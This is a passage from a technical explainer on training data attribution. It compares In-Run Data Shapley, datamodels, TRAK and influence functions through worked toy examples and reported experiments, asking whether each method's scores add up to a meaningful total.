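Retraining-based Data Shapley, with w = 0 as the empty model, also has a total of 4.5, but it gives each label 2.25. Training to completion on either label alone brings w to 2 or 4, which are equally far from 3. In-Run Data Shapley gives the label 4 a larger share because a single step from 0 on that label brings w closer to 3 than a step on the label 2 does.

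### First-order and second-order formulas

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, far too many to try at every update. The paper instead approximates the loss near w_t with a Taylor expansion, for which the Shapley values have a simple formula. The first-order version treats the validation loss as a straight line:

score of z ≈ η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

This is the gradient version of TracIn. The paper says it matches TracIn's idealised score, but Pruthi and colleagues define that score as the exact loss change. In-Run Data Shapley gives the exact score when the batch contains a single example, because that example receives the whole loss change.

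The second-order version subtracts a correction for curvature:

score of z ≈ η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z) − (η_t²/2) ∇ℓ(w_t, z)ᵀ H G

The corrections sum to (η_t²/2) GᵀHG, where G is the sum of the gradients in the batch and H is the Hessian of the validation loss, a matrix that describes how that loss's gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying this out gives a term for each example and a joint term for each pair of examples. The Shapley value splits each joint term equally between the two examples.

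In the two-observation example, H is 1. The labels' own terms are 0.5 and 2.0, and their joint term is 2.0, so the corrections are 1.5 and 3.0:

| Version | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Sum | Real fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| First-order | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Second-order | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Each formula gives exact Shapley values for an approximate utility, so the scores sum to the approximate loss change. The second-order sum equals the true loss change here because the loss is quadratic. For a neural network, the second-order error shrinks as the cube of the step size, and the first-order error shrinks as the square.

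To measure these errors, the researchers drew 20 random subsets from a batch during GPT-2 training and compared each subset's approximate utility with its real utility. The first-order error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. The second-order errors were below 2% and 4%, respectively. These averages exclude 20% of the measurements as outliers, because a loss change near zero makes the relative error very large. They also cover only single updates, so they don't measure how far the sum drifts over a full run.

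### What the curvature correction can't fix

The correction divides credit between copies of an example. If a batch contains the label 3 twice, one update from w = 0 moves w to 3. The first-order formula gives each copy 4.5, for a total of 9.0, and the second-order formula gives each 2.25. The paper says that an example's value falls when the training set contains many copies of it, but the correction includes only the examples in the current batch. If the copies are in different updates, the first one still gets more credit, as it does under TracIn.

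Scores can also keep growing after the model stops changing, as TracIn's do in the example with a test label of 5. The gradients of the two training labels cancel there, so G is zero and the correction disappears. The exact Shapley values grow in the same way, so a better approximation wouldn't stop the growth.

### Computing the scores during training

Calculating the scores directly requires a separate gradient for each example in the batch, whereas ordinary training needs only their sum. The paper avoids computing these separate gradients by using the ghost dot-product, a method adapted from research on private training.

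Consider a layer that multiplies an input vector a by a matrix of weights. For one example, the gradient with respect to those weights is the outer product of a and a second vector b, which contains the gradients at the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

If a and b have 1,000 entries each, the gradient has a million entries, but this formula requires only two dot products of length 1,000. Training already calculates a and b for every example. If we add the validation example to the batch, the backward pass that computes the gradients also gives us all the first-order scores. The training update then reuses the stored values, leaving out the validation example.

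For text, every token has its own a and b, so the shortcut saves memory only if the text is short relative to the size of the layer. Otherwise the algorithm computes that layer's gradients explicitly, within the same backward pass. The second-order scores need only one extra pass, because the product of H and G is the same for every example in the batch.

On one A100 GPU, computing first-order scores added almost no time to training, and computing second-order scores roughly doubled it. Both were more than 30 times faster than the direct calculation. However, the validation data must be available before training starts and take up memory in every batch.

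### The experiments on GPT-2

The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a public version of the large Pile text collection that leaves out copyrighted content. They used AdamW with weight decay and a limit on gradient size, but calculated the scores with the formulas for plain gradient descent. The published scores therefore need not sum to the fall in validation loss, although in theory they should.

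One experiment trained a model on a random subset of about 10 billion tokens and scored the texts against the Pile's validation set. Around 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. A new model trained without these texts needed about 25% fewer updates to reach a test loss of 3.75. Filtering with influence functions also sped up training, though slightly less.

The 16% covers only texts the first model was trained on. Its training run had 20,000 updates with 16 texts each, or 320,000 texts of up to 1,024 tokens, which is about 3% of the 10 billion tokens.

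The cutoff at zero is better justified here than in the skin lesion experiment, where it depended on the value of an empty model. Here, a negative score means that the text raised the validation loss, according to the approximation. Some of the removed texts were obviously bad, such as blank pages and strings of meaningless numbers. Others looked normal, and the researchers suspect they simply differed from the validation texts.

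Another experiment tested whether a text contributes to outputs that don't copy it. The researchers took three training texts and asked GPT-4 to write versions that were less and less similar. They used each version as the validation example and recorded where the original ranked among roughly 320,000 texts. For comparison they used influence functions and BM25, a search method that compares words:

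| Validation text | In-Run, second-order | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

One original was a Wikipedia passage about a band that mixes traditional and alternative music. Its "similar topic" version was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. The paper concludes that owners of training data should receive royalties even for outputs that don't resemble their work. The ranks show that the scores reflect more than shared wording, but a royalty depends on a text's share of the total loss reduction, and a text ranked 142nd out of 320,000 can still have a tiny share.

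The paper reports shares for whole domains of the Pile, with a mathematical text as the validation example. Scientific papers from arXiv had by far the largest share. General web pages helped at the very beginning of training, then had a negative effect that faded to zero. But the percentages leave out every domain with a negative total. If three domains scored 80, 40 and −20, the reported shares would be 67% and 33%, although the first domain's score is 80% of the total for all three.

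### Effects on later updates

Each game starts from the actual parameters w_t, which depend on all the earlier examples. The scores measure an example's immediate effect on the loss, but not its effect on the gradients of later examples.

Suppose a model predicts a × b, both parameters start at 0, the test label is 1 and the step size is 1. The first training example has the loss ½(a − 1)² and moves a to 1. The prediction is still 0, so this example scores 0. The second has the loss ½(ab − 1)² and moves b to 1. The test loss falls from ½ to 0, so the second example scores ½.

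The total is right, but the second example could not have changed the loss alone. With a at 0, its gradient would have been zero and the model would not have changed. Retraining-based Data Shapley would give each example ¼. The paper describes a subset's utility over the whole run as the loss change from training on only that subset. That description doesn't fit here, because the in-run utility of the second example alone is ½, but training on it alone leaves the loss unchanged.

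Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, include these later effects. They ask how much higher the final loss would be if one update omitted an example and all later updates used the same batches as before. Their estimate is

η_t ∇ℓ(w_T, z′) · [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

Here I is the identity matrix, and H_k is the Hessian of the training loss at update k. Each factor in the brackets carries the change in the parameters through one later update. Later examples similar to z usually shrink its effect, because the model could have learned the same thing from them. Only the gradient at z′ depends on the test example, so the rest can be stored as a "data value embedding" and used for new test examples after training.

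These scores have no fixed total. In the a × b example, omitting either training example leaves the final loss at ½ instead of 0, so the exact scores sum to 1, twice the loss reduction. In the single update on the labels 2 and 4, omitting the label 2 raises the final loss by 0.5 and omitting the label 4 raises it by 2.0. These scores sum to 2.5, although the loss fell by 4.5. Each score compares the actual run with a different hypothetical run, so there are no intermediate losses to cancel when the scores are added. The gradient estimate gives both labels 0 because the test gradient is zero at w = 3.

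The two methods also give different results for when data matter. In the GPT-2 experiment with mathematical text, the average In-Run scores moved towards zero as training progressed, because the loss was falling more slowly. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, another language model, on 1% of the Pile and found that influence was high for a short period at the start, stayed low for a long period, then rose gradually towards the end. The last examples can have a large effect on the final model because few updates follow to reduce it.

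Deng and colleagues found that estimates of an example's effect through later updates become less accurate as the learning rate and the number of remaining updates grow. Adapting the estimate to AdamW raised its rank correlation with retraining on GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.84 at a learning rate of 0.00001. For a small image network with a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation was only 0.09 even with the adapted method. When they used the scores to select training data, looking a limited number of updates ahead often worked as well as or better than looking to the end of training.

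Even when an attribution includes an example's later effects, the calculation keeps the remaining batches the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this fails when the model influences which data it receives next, because removing an example would also change the later data. Dependence on the training path also creates a privacy problem. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) notes that it is hard to limit how much one person's data can change such scores.

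### With Adam, an empty update still moves the model

U_t(empty) is zero under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, whose momentum keeps moving the parameters even if the current batch contributes no gradient. The Shapley values for one Adam update therefore sum to the full loss change minus the change from momentum alone. With the usual setting, 90% of the momentum comes from earlier updates, so subtracting its effect can remove most of the total.

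Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* that holds Adam's stored averages fixed during each update. An example's score is the estimated loss change from an Adam step that combines the momentum with that example's gradient. They describe the result as additive, but the formula gives each example in the batch the full momentum term, which the real update includes only once.

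The sum can therefore be far too large. Suppose training averages gradients over a batch of 16 examples, all with the same gradient, which has been constant for some time. Each example's score then equals the loss change of the whole batch, so the scores sum to 16 times the real change. Dividing the current gradients by 16 would still leave the sum at 14.5 times the real change, because each of the 16 scores would still include the full momentum term.

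Their experiments give good reasons to take the optimiser into account. Estimates of retraining-based Shapley values for the same data and model had a correlation of only 0.06 between plain gradient descent and Adam. Within an Adam run, their formula had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of single updates, compared with 0.84 for the formula for plain gradient descent. A faster approximation kept 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2 small. These results support the formula's accuracy for individual examples, but they don't test the sum.

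Ding and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test with a smaller language model and about 1,000 training texts, and their result is hard to reconcile with the original experiments. For validation texts that were nearly identical to the original, the older formula ranked the original 166th on average, while the new one ranked it third or fourth. In the GPT-2 study, the older formula had ranked it first among 320,000, even though it didn't account for AdamW there either. The two studies used different models and texts, so we can't attribute the gap to the optimiser alone.

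With Adam, attributions can still sum to the update's loss change if we give momentum its own entry or assign its effect to the examples whose gradients produced it, as Eichin and colleagues do for AdamW.

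## Datamodels: fitted weights plus a fitted intercept

TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley divide up the change in loss over a single training run. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead trained hundreds of thousands of models on random subsets of a dataset, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. The formula adds the weights of those examples to an intercept, which is the prediction when no example is present. Each weight is an example's attribution score, so the scores sum to the predicted output for the full training set minus the intercept.

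The way Ilyas and colleagues drew their subsets leaves the intercept undetermined, even though it looks like a natural baseline. It is a prediction for a model that has seen no data, and they never trained such a model.

### From random subsets to weights

For a given test image, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a share α, such as 50%, and draw many random subsets that each contain that share of the n training examples.
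2. Train a new model on each subset.
3. Run each model on the test image and record the correct-class margin. This is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class, so it is positive when the model is right.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the subset.

The formula is

g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

where θ₀ is the intercept and θᵢ is the weight of example i. The fit minimises the average squared error plus λ Σ|θᵢ|, an L1 penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. It expresses the assumption that a prediction depends on few training examples. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new subsets worse than a penalised fit to only 10,000.

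The same trained models are used for every test image, so a new image requires repeating only steps 3 and 4. Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin over correctness because, for more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, the models they trained were either all right or all wrong, which left no variation to fit.

We predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the group's weights. The intercept cancels because it is part of both the prediction with the group and the prediction without it.

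### Subsets of equal size can't determine the total

Ilyas and colleagues list as an advantage of their approach that training examples are easy to remove, whereas pixels are hard to remove from an image. This is true when removing one example, or half of them. But every subset in a fit has the same size, k = αn, so the data contain no information about what happens when the model is trained on no examples or on all n.

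Adding any number c to every weight and subtracting ck from the intercept leaves the fit equally good, because each subset contains exactly k examples and the two changes to its prediction cancel. But the total of the scores changes by cn, and the prediction for the full dataset changes by c(n − k).

In the two-observation example, the subsets of size one each contain a single label. Training on the label 2 gives a prediction of 2, and training on the label 4 gives 4. An intercept of 0 with weights of 2 and 4 fits both predictions exactly, as does an intercept of 3 with weights of −1 and +1. For the full dataset, the first formula predicts 6 and the second predicts 3. The true value is 3, but the two sampled models provide no basis for choosing the second formula over the first.

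Let T be the sum of the weights and Ū the average output over all subsets of size αn. Every formula with the best fit then has

- an intercept of Ū − αT
- a prediction for the full dataset of Ū + (1 − α)T.

The sampled models determine Ū but not T. Drawing more subsets of the same size doesn't help.

### What the L1 penalty chooses

The penalty does differ between these formulas, because it grows with the absolute values of the weights. Adding c to every weight changes Σ|θᵢ|, which is smallest when c makes the median weight zero.

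Suppose that out of 1,000 weights, 840 are zero, 100 are positive and 60 are negative. Raising them all by a small c adds 840c to the penalty for the zeros and 100c for the positive weights, and subtracts 60c for the negative ones, so the penalty grows by 880c. Lowering them all by c increases it by 800c. The penalty therefore fixes the total of the weights, provided that it doesn't apply to the intercept.

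Using the penalty therefore means assuming that the typical training example has no effect. If 1,000 examples each raise the output by 0.01, starting from 0, every subset of 500 has an output of 5. The L1 fit puts all of this output into the intercept and sets every weight to zero, which fits every sampled subset perfectly. But it predicts 5 for the full dataset, where the true output is 10, and its scores sum to 0 instead of 10.

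With our two labels, the penalty doesn't even select a single formula. The absolute weights sum to 2 for any intercept between 2 and 4, so all of these formulas tie. As the intercept rises from 2 to 4, the prediction for the full dataset falls from 4 to 2.

Ilyas and colleagues give few details about the intercept. They include θ₀ when they define the formula, then leave it out of the notation. Their objective penalises only the weights, and the appendix on their solver doesn't mention the intercept. In another appendix, they list the intercept among the differences from older methods and suggest that it "may help generalization". The lab's public code, MadryLab's *Fast GPU-Enabled LASSO*, keeps the intercepts in a separate vector that starts at zero.

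Penalising the intercept as well might not change much. In the example with 1,000 equal effects, an intercept of 5 would add 5λ to the penalty, while weights of 0.01 would add 10λ, so the fit would still use the intercept rather than the weights.

Cross-validation can't check the choice either. Ilyas and colleagues tried 100 values of λ for each test image and kept the one that best predicted the outputs of 50,000 held-out models. Those models were trained on subsets of the same size as the other models, so a formula with a badly wrong total could still predict their outputs best.

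### Other ways to fix the constant

Park et al. and Ilyas et al. both write the fitting objective without an intercept. If we took that literally and dropped the penalty, the weights would have to produce the whole output. Their sum would be Ū/α, which is twice the average output when each subset holds half the data and ten times when it holds a tenth.

An older estimate by Feldman and Zhang scores example i by the average output of models trained with i minus the average output of models trained without it. If the averages are taken over all training subsets of one size, these scores sum to zero.

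Ilyas and colleagues prove that this estimate matches a least-squares fit up to scale when each subset contains half the data. They code each example as +1 if it is in the subset and −1 if it isn't, so the codes for any subset sum to zero. The proof then inverts a matrix, but that matrix has no inverse because adding the same number to every weight doesn't change any prediction. The result holds only for the least-squares solution whose weights sum to zero.

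The table shows five ways to set the constant for the two labels. Every formula fits the two single-label models exactly, assuming λ is too small to affect the fit.

| Rule for the constant | Intercept | Label 2 | Label 4 | Total | Prediction for both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Intercept set to an empty model of w = 10 | 10 | −8 | −6 | −14 | −4 |
| L1 penalty on the weights and the intercept | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
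| L1 penalty on the weights only | 2 to 4 | 0 to −2 | 2 to 0 | 2 to −2 | 4 to 2 |
| Weights that sum to zero | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The last row's prediction for the full dataset is correct only because the true output happens to equal the average of 2 and 4. The second row shows that using an untrained model's real output as the intercept can make the prediction for the full dataset worse.

### Including each example independently

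The ambiguity disappears if the subsets vary in size. Suppose we flip a coin for each example to decide whether to include it. With two examples, labeled 2 and 4, the four possible subsets are equally likely. If the empty model is w = 0, the models trained on these subsets output 0 for no examples, 2 for the first alone, 4 for the second alone and 3 for both.

The best linear fit is now unique. Each weight is the average output with the label minus the average output without it:

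- label 2: (2 + 3)/2 − (0 + 4)/2 = 0.5
- label 4: (4 + 3)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = 2.5

The average output is 2.25, and each label appears in half of the subsets, so the intercept is 2.25 − ½(0.5 + 2.5) = 0.75. The formula predicts 3.75 for both labels, where the true output is 3, and 0.75 for no labels, where the true output is 0. Both predictions are 0.75 too high, so their difference, which is the sum of the weights, is still the correct total of 3.

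These errors can't be removed by training more models, because the data aren't linear. On its own, the label 4 raises the prediction by 4, but if the label 2 is already there, it raises it by only 1. Saunshi and colleagues studied datamodels with harmonic analysis, which separates such interactions from the individual effects. If z₂ and z₄ are +1 for a label that is present and −1 for one that is absent, the output is exactly

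2.25 + 0.25z₂ + 1.25z₄ − 0.75z₂z₄

The linear fit keeps the first three terms. The last term is the residual, which has magnitude 0.75 for every subset and accounts for about 26% of the variance in the outputs.

With n examples, every pair, triple and larger group has its own interaction term. The mean squared error of the best linear fit is the sum of the squared coefficients of these terms. A small average error means the interactions are weak on a typical subset, where many of them cancel. It doesn't guarantee a small error at the full or empty dataset, where the terms can add up.

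### The weights are average marginal effects

When every subset is equally likely, the weights are Banzhaf values, which average an example's marginal contribution over all subsets of the other examples. The weight on example i is the average output with i minus the average output without it. Pairing each subset that lacks i with the same subset plus i shows that this difference is the average gain from adding i. Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same for two examples, so the weights of 0.5 and 2.5 match the Data Shapley scores computed with w = 0 as the empty model.

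For larger datasets, the total is the sum of the Banzhaf values, which can be far from U(D) − U(empty). Take the ten identical copies from the discussion of Data Shapley, any one of which is enough for an accuracy of 1. We can include each copy with probability p instead of one half. The weight of a copy is then the chance that all nine others are missing:

| Probability p | Weight of each copy | Total | Intercept | Prediction for all ten |
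|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.387 | 3.87 | 0.26 | 4.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000001 | 0.00000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True value | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At p = 0.5, the fit's typical error is only about 0.03, but its intercept predicts 99% accuracy for a model trained on no data, when the true accuracy is 0. Almost every sampled subset contains at least one copy, so the case where all copies are missing hardly affects the fit.

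Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect for a picture of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain similar pictures, so no single one gets much weight even though their combined effect is significant. Smaller subsets sometimes contain none of them, so the fit gives each one a share of the effect. In the table, though, the small subsets overshoot because a copy's effect is largest when it is alone, and the formula counts that effect ten times.

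### The total is a slope

With independent sampling, if we raise the probability of including example i by a small amount, the average output rises by θᵢ times that amount. Raising every example's probability by the same amount raises the average output by the sum of the weights times that amount, so the sum of the weights is the slope of the average output as a function of p.

The accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 show how much this slope can vary. Their models reached 71.60% on a tenth of the training images, 81.62% on a fifth, 89.61% on half, 91.77% on three quarters and 93.00% on all of them. The table draws a straight line through each neighbouring pair of sizes and extends it to both ends:

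| Sizes used for the line | Slope = total | Accuracy with no data | Accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 100.2 points | 61.6% | 161.8% |
| 20% and 50% | 26.6 points | 76.3% | 102.9% |
| 50% and 75% | 8.6 points | 85.3% | 93.9% |
| 75% and 100% | 4.9 points | 88.1% | 93.0% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the true gap is 83 points, and none of the lines comes close to it. Ilyas and colleagues fitted margins instead of accuracy, but the same problem arises when a formula that is linear in the examples is fitted to any output that rises quickly and then levels off. If α is close to 1, the intercept is best read as the point where a line drawn near the full dataset meets the axis.

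Averaging the slope over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives U(D) − U(empty), the total rise in the average output. Ilyas and colleagues point out that each example's Shapley value is the same kind of average, taken over that example's weight. For the label 2, the weight at probability p is 2 − 3p, which averages to 0.5. For the label 4, it is 4 − 3p, which averages to 2.5. Integrated Gradients does the same calculation when the features are the probabilities of inclusion, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. A datamodel uses the slope at a single value of p.

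The paper's appendix describes the weights as a linear approximation around α and writes the constant as the output for the empty dataset. The constant equals that output only if the approximation is taken around α = 0. A tangent at α generally has a different intercept, such as the 0.75 in our two-label example.

### How precisely could we measure the total?

Independent sampling determines the total in principle, but the subsets of a large dataset hardly vary in size. With 50,000 examples and a probability of one half, the size has a standard deviation of 112, or about 0.2% of the dataset. The estimate of the total has to come from these small differences in size. Even with 300,000 models, its standard error would be about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the outputs around the fitted line.

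Varying the subset size deliberately would be better. If half of the models trained on 40% of the data and half on 60%, the same number of models would estimate the slope with a standard error about 45 times smaller. That slope would still describe only the middle of the range, so estimating U(D) − U(empty) would require some models trained on very little data and some trained on all of it.

### What four million models showed

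Ilyas and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a dataset of satellite images:

| Share of the data in each subset | Models for CIFAR-10 | Models for FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | none |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

They fitted a separate datamodel for each subset size. To test the fit, they drew new subsets of that size, trained 100 models on each and compared the average margin with the prediction. The correlation was above 0.99.

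This figure pools all test images. Some images are much easier than others, and each image's intercept captures this even if every weight is zero, so part of the correlation comes from the intercepts. The relationship also looks linear for three random images that the paper plots separately. In another comparison, averaged over test images, datamodels fitted to 100,000 models had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the margins, compared with 0.21 for Feldman and Zhang's type of estimate. Differences between images don't contribute to these lower figures, which are also more affected by the randomness of training.

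The formula also worked for training sets larger than the subsets it was fitted to. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full CIFAR-10 training set, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. The correlation was 0.96 for datamodels fitted to subsets half the size of the full set. On FMoW, it was 0.90 for datamodels fitted to subsets containing three quarters of the data. The correlation on CIFAR-10 remained high when they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the dataset, but the predictions became less exact.

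One of these tests bears on the uniform shift, though none of them involves the intercept. The researchers removed up to 2,560 images with a weight of zero, and the margin hardly changed. If every weight were too low by c, removing all 2,560 would have lowered the margin by 2,560c. The L1 penalty's assumption that a typical image has no effect therefore seems nearly right close to the full dataset. But the full dataset is about 20 times as large as the largest group removed, so an effect too small to notice in this test could still change the total noticeably.

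One application depends on the size of the weights as well as their order. To estimate how many training images a correct prediction depends on, Ilyas and colleagues add up the largest weights until the sum exceeds the image's average margin. These estimates correlated well with the numbers found by retraining. For about half of the 300 test images, removing at most 250 well-chosen training images was enough to cause a wrong prediction. The calculation uses the actual margin as its target, so an error in the intercept doesn't affect the estimate.

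### The standard test can't detect a wrong total

Researchers now often compare attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. For one test example, it takes three steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train models on each subset and record the true output for the test example.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the true outputs.

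The score for a test set is the average over its examples. A score of 1 means the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order. Between 100 and 500 trained models are usually enough for a stable estimate, far fewer than a datamodel needs.

An intercept would add the same number to every sum, so it can't change their order. Adding the same number to every score can't change the order either, because every subset has the same size, and neither can multiplying every score by a positive number. For our two labels, scores of 2 and 4, scores of −1 and +1, and scores of 102 and 104 all have a perfect LDS on subsets of size one, but their totals are 6, 0 and 206.

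Using subsets of different sizes would detect some shifts in the scores. For example, if we use all four subsets of the two labels and set w = 0 for the empty model, the rank correlation with the true outputs is 0.8 for scores of 2 and 4, but 0.63 for scores of −1 and +1. The intercept and the scale would still not affect the result. To test a total, we would have to measure errors in the units of the output, and include both models trained on the full dataset and models in the chosen reference state.

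The LDS is a good test of whether scores can predict which of two equally large training sets leads to a higher output, but a high LDS is not evidence that the scores are shares of any total.

### TRAK leaves out the constant

TRAK, Park and colleagues' own method, aims to predict retraining as well as datamodels do at a small fraction of the cost. It matched them on an image task and a language task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Instead of fitting weights to many models, it approximates one trained network by a linear function of its parameters w:

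output for z ≈ φ(z) · w + b(z)

Here φ(z) is the gradient of the output at the trained parameters w*, and b(z) is the output at w* minus φ(z) · w*. The approximation turns the network into a logistic regression, for which a formula for the effect of removing one example has been known for decades. TRAK uses a simplified version:

score of example i = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

The matrix Φ contains the gradients φᵢ of all training examples, reduced in dimension by a random projection. The probability that the model assigns to the correct label of example i is pᵢ. The constant b(z) doesn't appear because it is part of the output with and without the example, so it cancels in the difference.

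Adding up the scores leaves the sum of φᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the negative gradient of the training loss. This gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so the scores of a fully trained model sum to zero. In practice, training stops early or includes weight decay, and TRAK averages over several models, so the sum is only roughly zero.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) dropped the factor 1 − pᵢ from the formula. Large networks are often so confident that this factor rounds to zero, which makes many scores zero too. Predictions were as good or better without it. But dropping the factor also changes the total to a strange quantity: the prediction for the test example from a regression fitted on the gradients with a target of 1 for every training example.

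The two-observation example shows the difference. The gradient of the prediction w is 1 for every observation, and for a squared loss the factor 1 − pᵢ becomes the label minus the prediction, which is −1 for the label 2 and +1 for the label 4:

| Version | Label 2 | Label 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of removal | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| TRAK | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TRAK without the last factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

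The simplified formula gives half of each exact effect, which doesn't matter for a ranking. Dropping the last factor here removes all information about the labels, so the total would be 1 for any two labels. Less is lost in classification, where 1 − pᵢ is never negative and leaving it out changes the size of a score but not its sign.

Khaddaj and colleagues also define a datamodel as a sum of fixed scores, one per training example, that predicts the test loss with no intercept. Taken literally, this predicts a perfect loss of zero for a model trained on no data. Their results don't depend on the missing intercept, because they evaluated attribution with the LDS. Scores from a network up to 1,000 times smaller predicted a large ImageNet classifier almost as well as the large network's own scores, with an LDS of 0.19 instead of 0.21.

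They also used datamodels to choose training data for a language model with 760 million parameters. The selected data improved its accuracy on two language tasks compared with a random selection, even when the scores came from a smaller model. Choosing a fixed number of texts requires only a ranking, so the missing intercept made no difference here either.

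## Influence functions and Integrated Influence: a total of zero, and a baseline of changed labels

For a fully trained model, TRAK scores sum to zero, and so do the scores from influence functions, an older method from statistics. An influence function measures how an output changes when one training example is weighted slightly more or less. Integrated Influence makes a larger change, from a relabelled dataset back to the real one.

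### Reweighting one example

Let cᵢ be the weight of training example i. A weight of 1 means that the example counts once, and a weight of 0 removes it. Training then minimises Σ cᵢℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and θ stands for the parameters. The influence of example i on an output f is the slope of f in cᵢ when all weights are 1:

score of i = ∂f/∂cᵢ = −∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ at the trained parameters, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. A larger weight pushes the parameters in the direction of −gᵢ. H⁻¹ determines how far they move before the gradients of the other examples offset the push, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in the output. If the slope stayed the same down to cᵢ = 0, the score would equal the output with the example minus the output without it. Some papers use the opposite sign.

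In the two-observation example, H = 2 and the gradients at w = 3 are 1 for the label 2 and −1 for the label 4, so the scores for the prediction are −0.5 and +0.5. Robust statistics uses a different scale. The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* measures how a statistic changes as a small share of the whole distribution moves to one point. For an average, the result is the point minus the average, so the labels score −1 and +1.

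These classical scores equal the leave-one-out scores, but only because there are two examples. Removing one of n labels changes the average by (label − average)/(n − 1), while the slope estimates this change as (label − average)/n. The rest of this section uses the slope because it estimates the effect of a removal.

### Why the total is zero

At an unregularised optimum, the training gradients cancel: Σgᵢ = 0. The sum of the scores is therefore

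−∇f · H⁻¹Σgᵢ = 0

The proof works for any output f. In the classical version, spreading a small share of the distribution over all points, in proportion to how common each point already is, leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average influence is zero.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number s doesn't change the model either, because it multiplies the training loss by s and leaves the minimum where it was. For example, two copies each of the labels 2 and 4 still have an average of 3. The output's slope in this direction is therefore zero. That slope is the sum of the slopes for the individual weights, so those slopes sum to zero.

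The model still predicts 3 as s shrinks, even at s = 0.001, and the minimum disappears only at s = 0. Averaging the slopes from s = 0 to s = 1, as Integrated Gradients does for features, doesn't fix the total. The slopes are −0.5/s for the label 2 and +0.5/s for the label 4, so their averages are infinite, with opposite signs.

The proof doesn't depend on H, so replacing H⁻¹ with a matrix that is easier to compute keeps the total at zero, but normalising the gradients does not. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in scaling gradients to length 1 so that a few large ones don't dominate. With the labels 2, 2 and 5, the average is 3 and the scores are −⅓, −⅓ and +⅔. After normalisation, the scores become −1, −1 and +1, which sum to −1.

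### What a penalty or an early stop leaves over

Many models train with an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², which pulls the parameters towards zero. The training gradients then balance the penalty instead of cancelling, so Σgᵢ = −λθ, and the scores sum to

λ ∇f · (H + λI)⁻¹θ

With λ = 1, the labels 2 and 4 give w = 2, the same prediction as a Bayesian model with a prior mean of 0. The example labelled 2 scores 0 and the example labelled 4 scores 0.67, so the total is 0.67. This isn't zero because the penalty stays the same size when all the examples gain weight, so more weight on the data moves w from 2 towards the labels' mean of 3.

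The gap to the empty model, w = 0, is 2. The total of 0.67 is only the slope at the full dataset. Averaging the slopes from s = 0 to s = 1 now works and gives 0.45 and 1.55, which sum to 2 and are close to the Shapley values of 0.5 and 1.5.

The scores leave a different remainder when training stops early. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that in practice the gradients and the Hessian come from the final parameters of one run, which may not be optimal. Suppose training on our two labels stops at w = 2.5. The scores are −0.25 and 0.75, and their sum of 0.5 is the distance from w to the optimum at 3. In general, −H⁻¹Σgᵢ is one step of Newton's method towards the optimum, so the scores sum to an estimate of what the remaining training would change, not to what training has achieved so far.

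A neural network can have many minima, but the training examples' gradients cancel at each of them. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, differentiate through a whole training run. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting slope converges to the influence function formula as the run approaches a local minimum, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. That component depends on the history of the run, so it doesn't have to cancel when we add up the examples.

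### Adding scores over groups

To estimate the effect of removing a group, we add up its members' scores. If S is the set of examples that remain, the zero total lets us write the estimate as

estimated output for S = f(D) + Σ scoreᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

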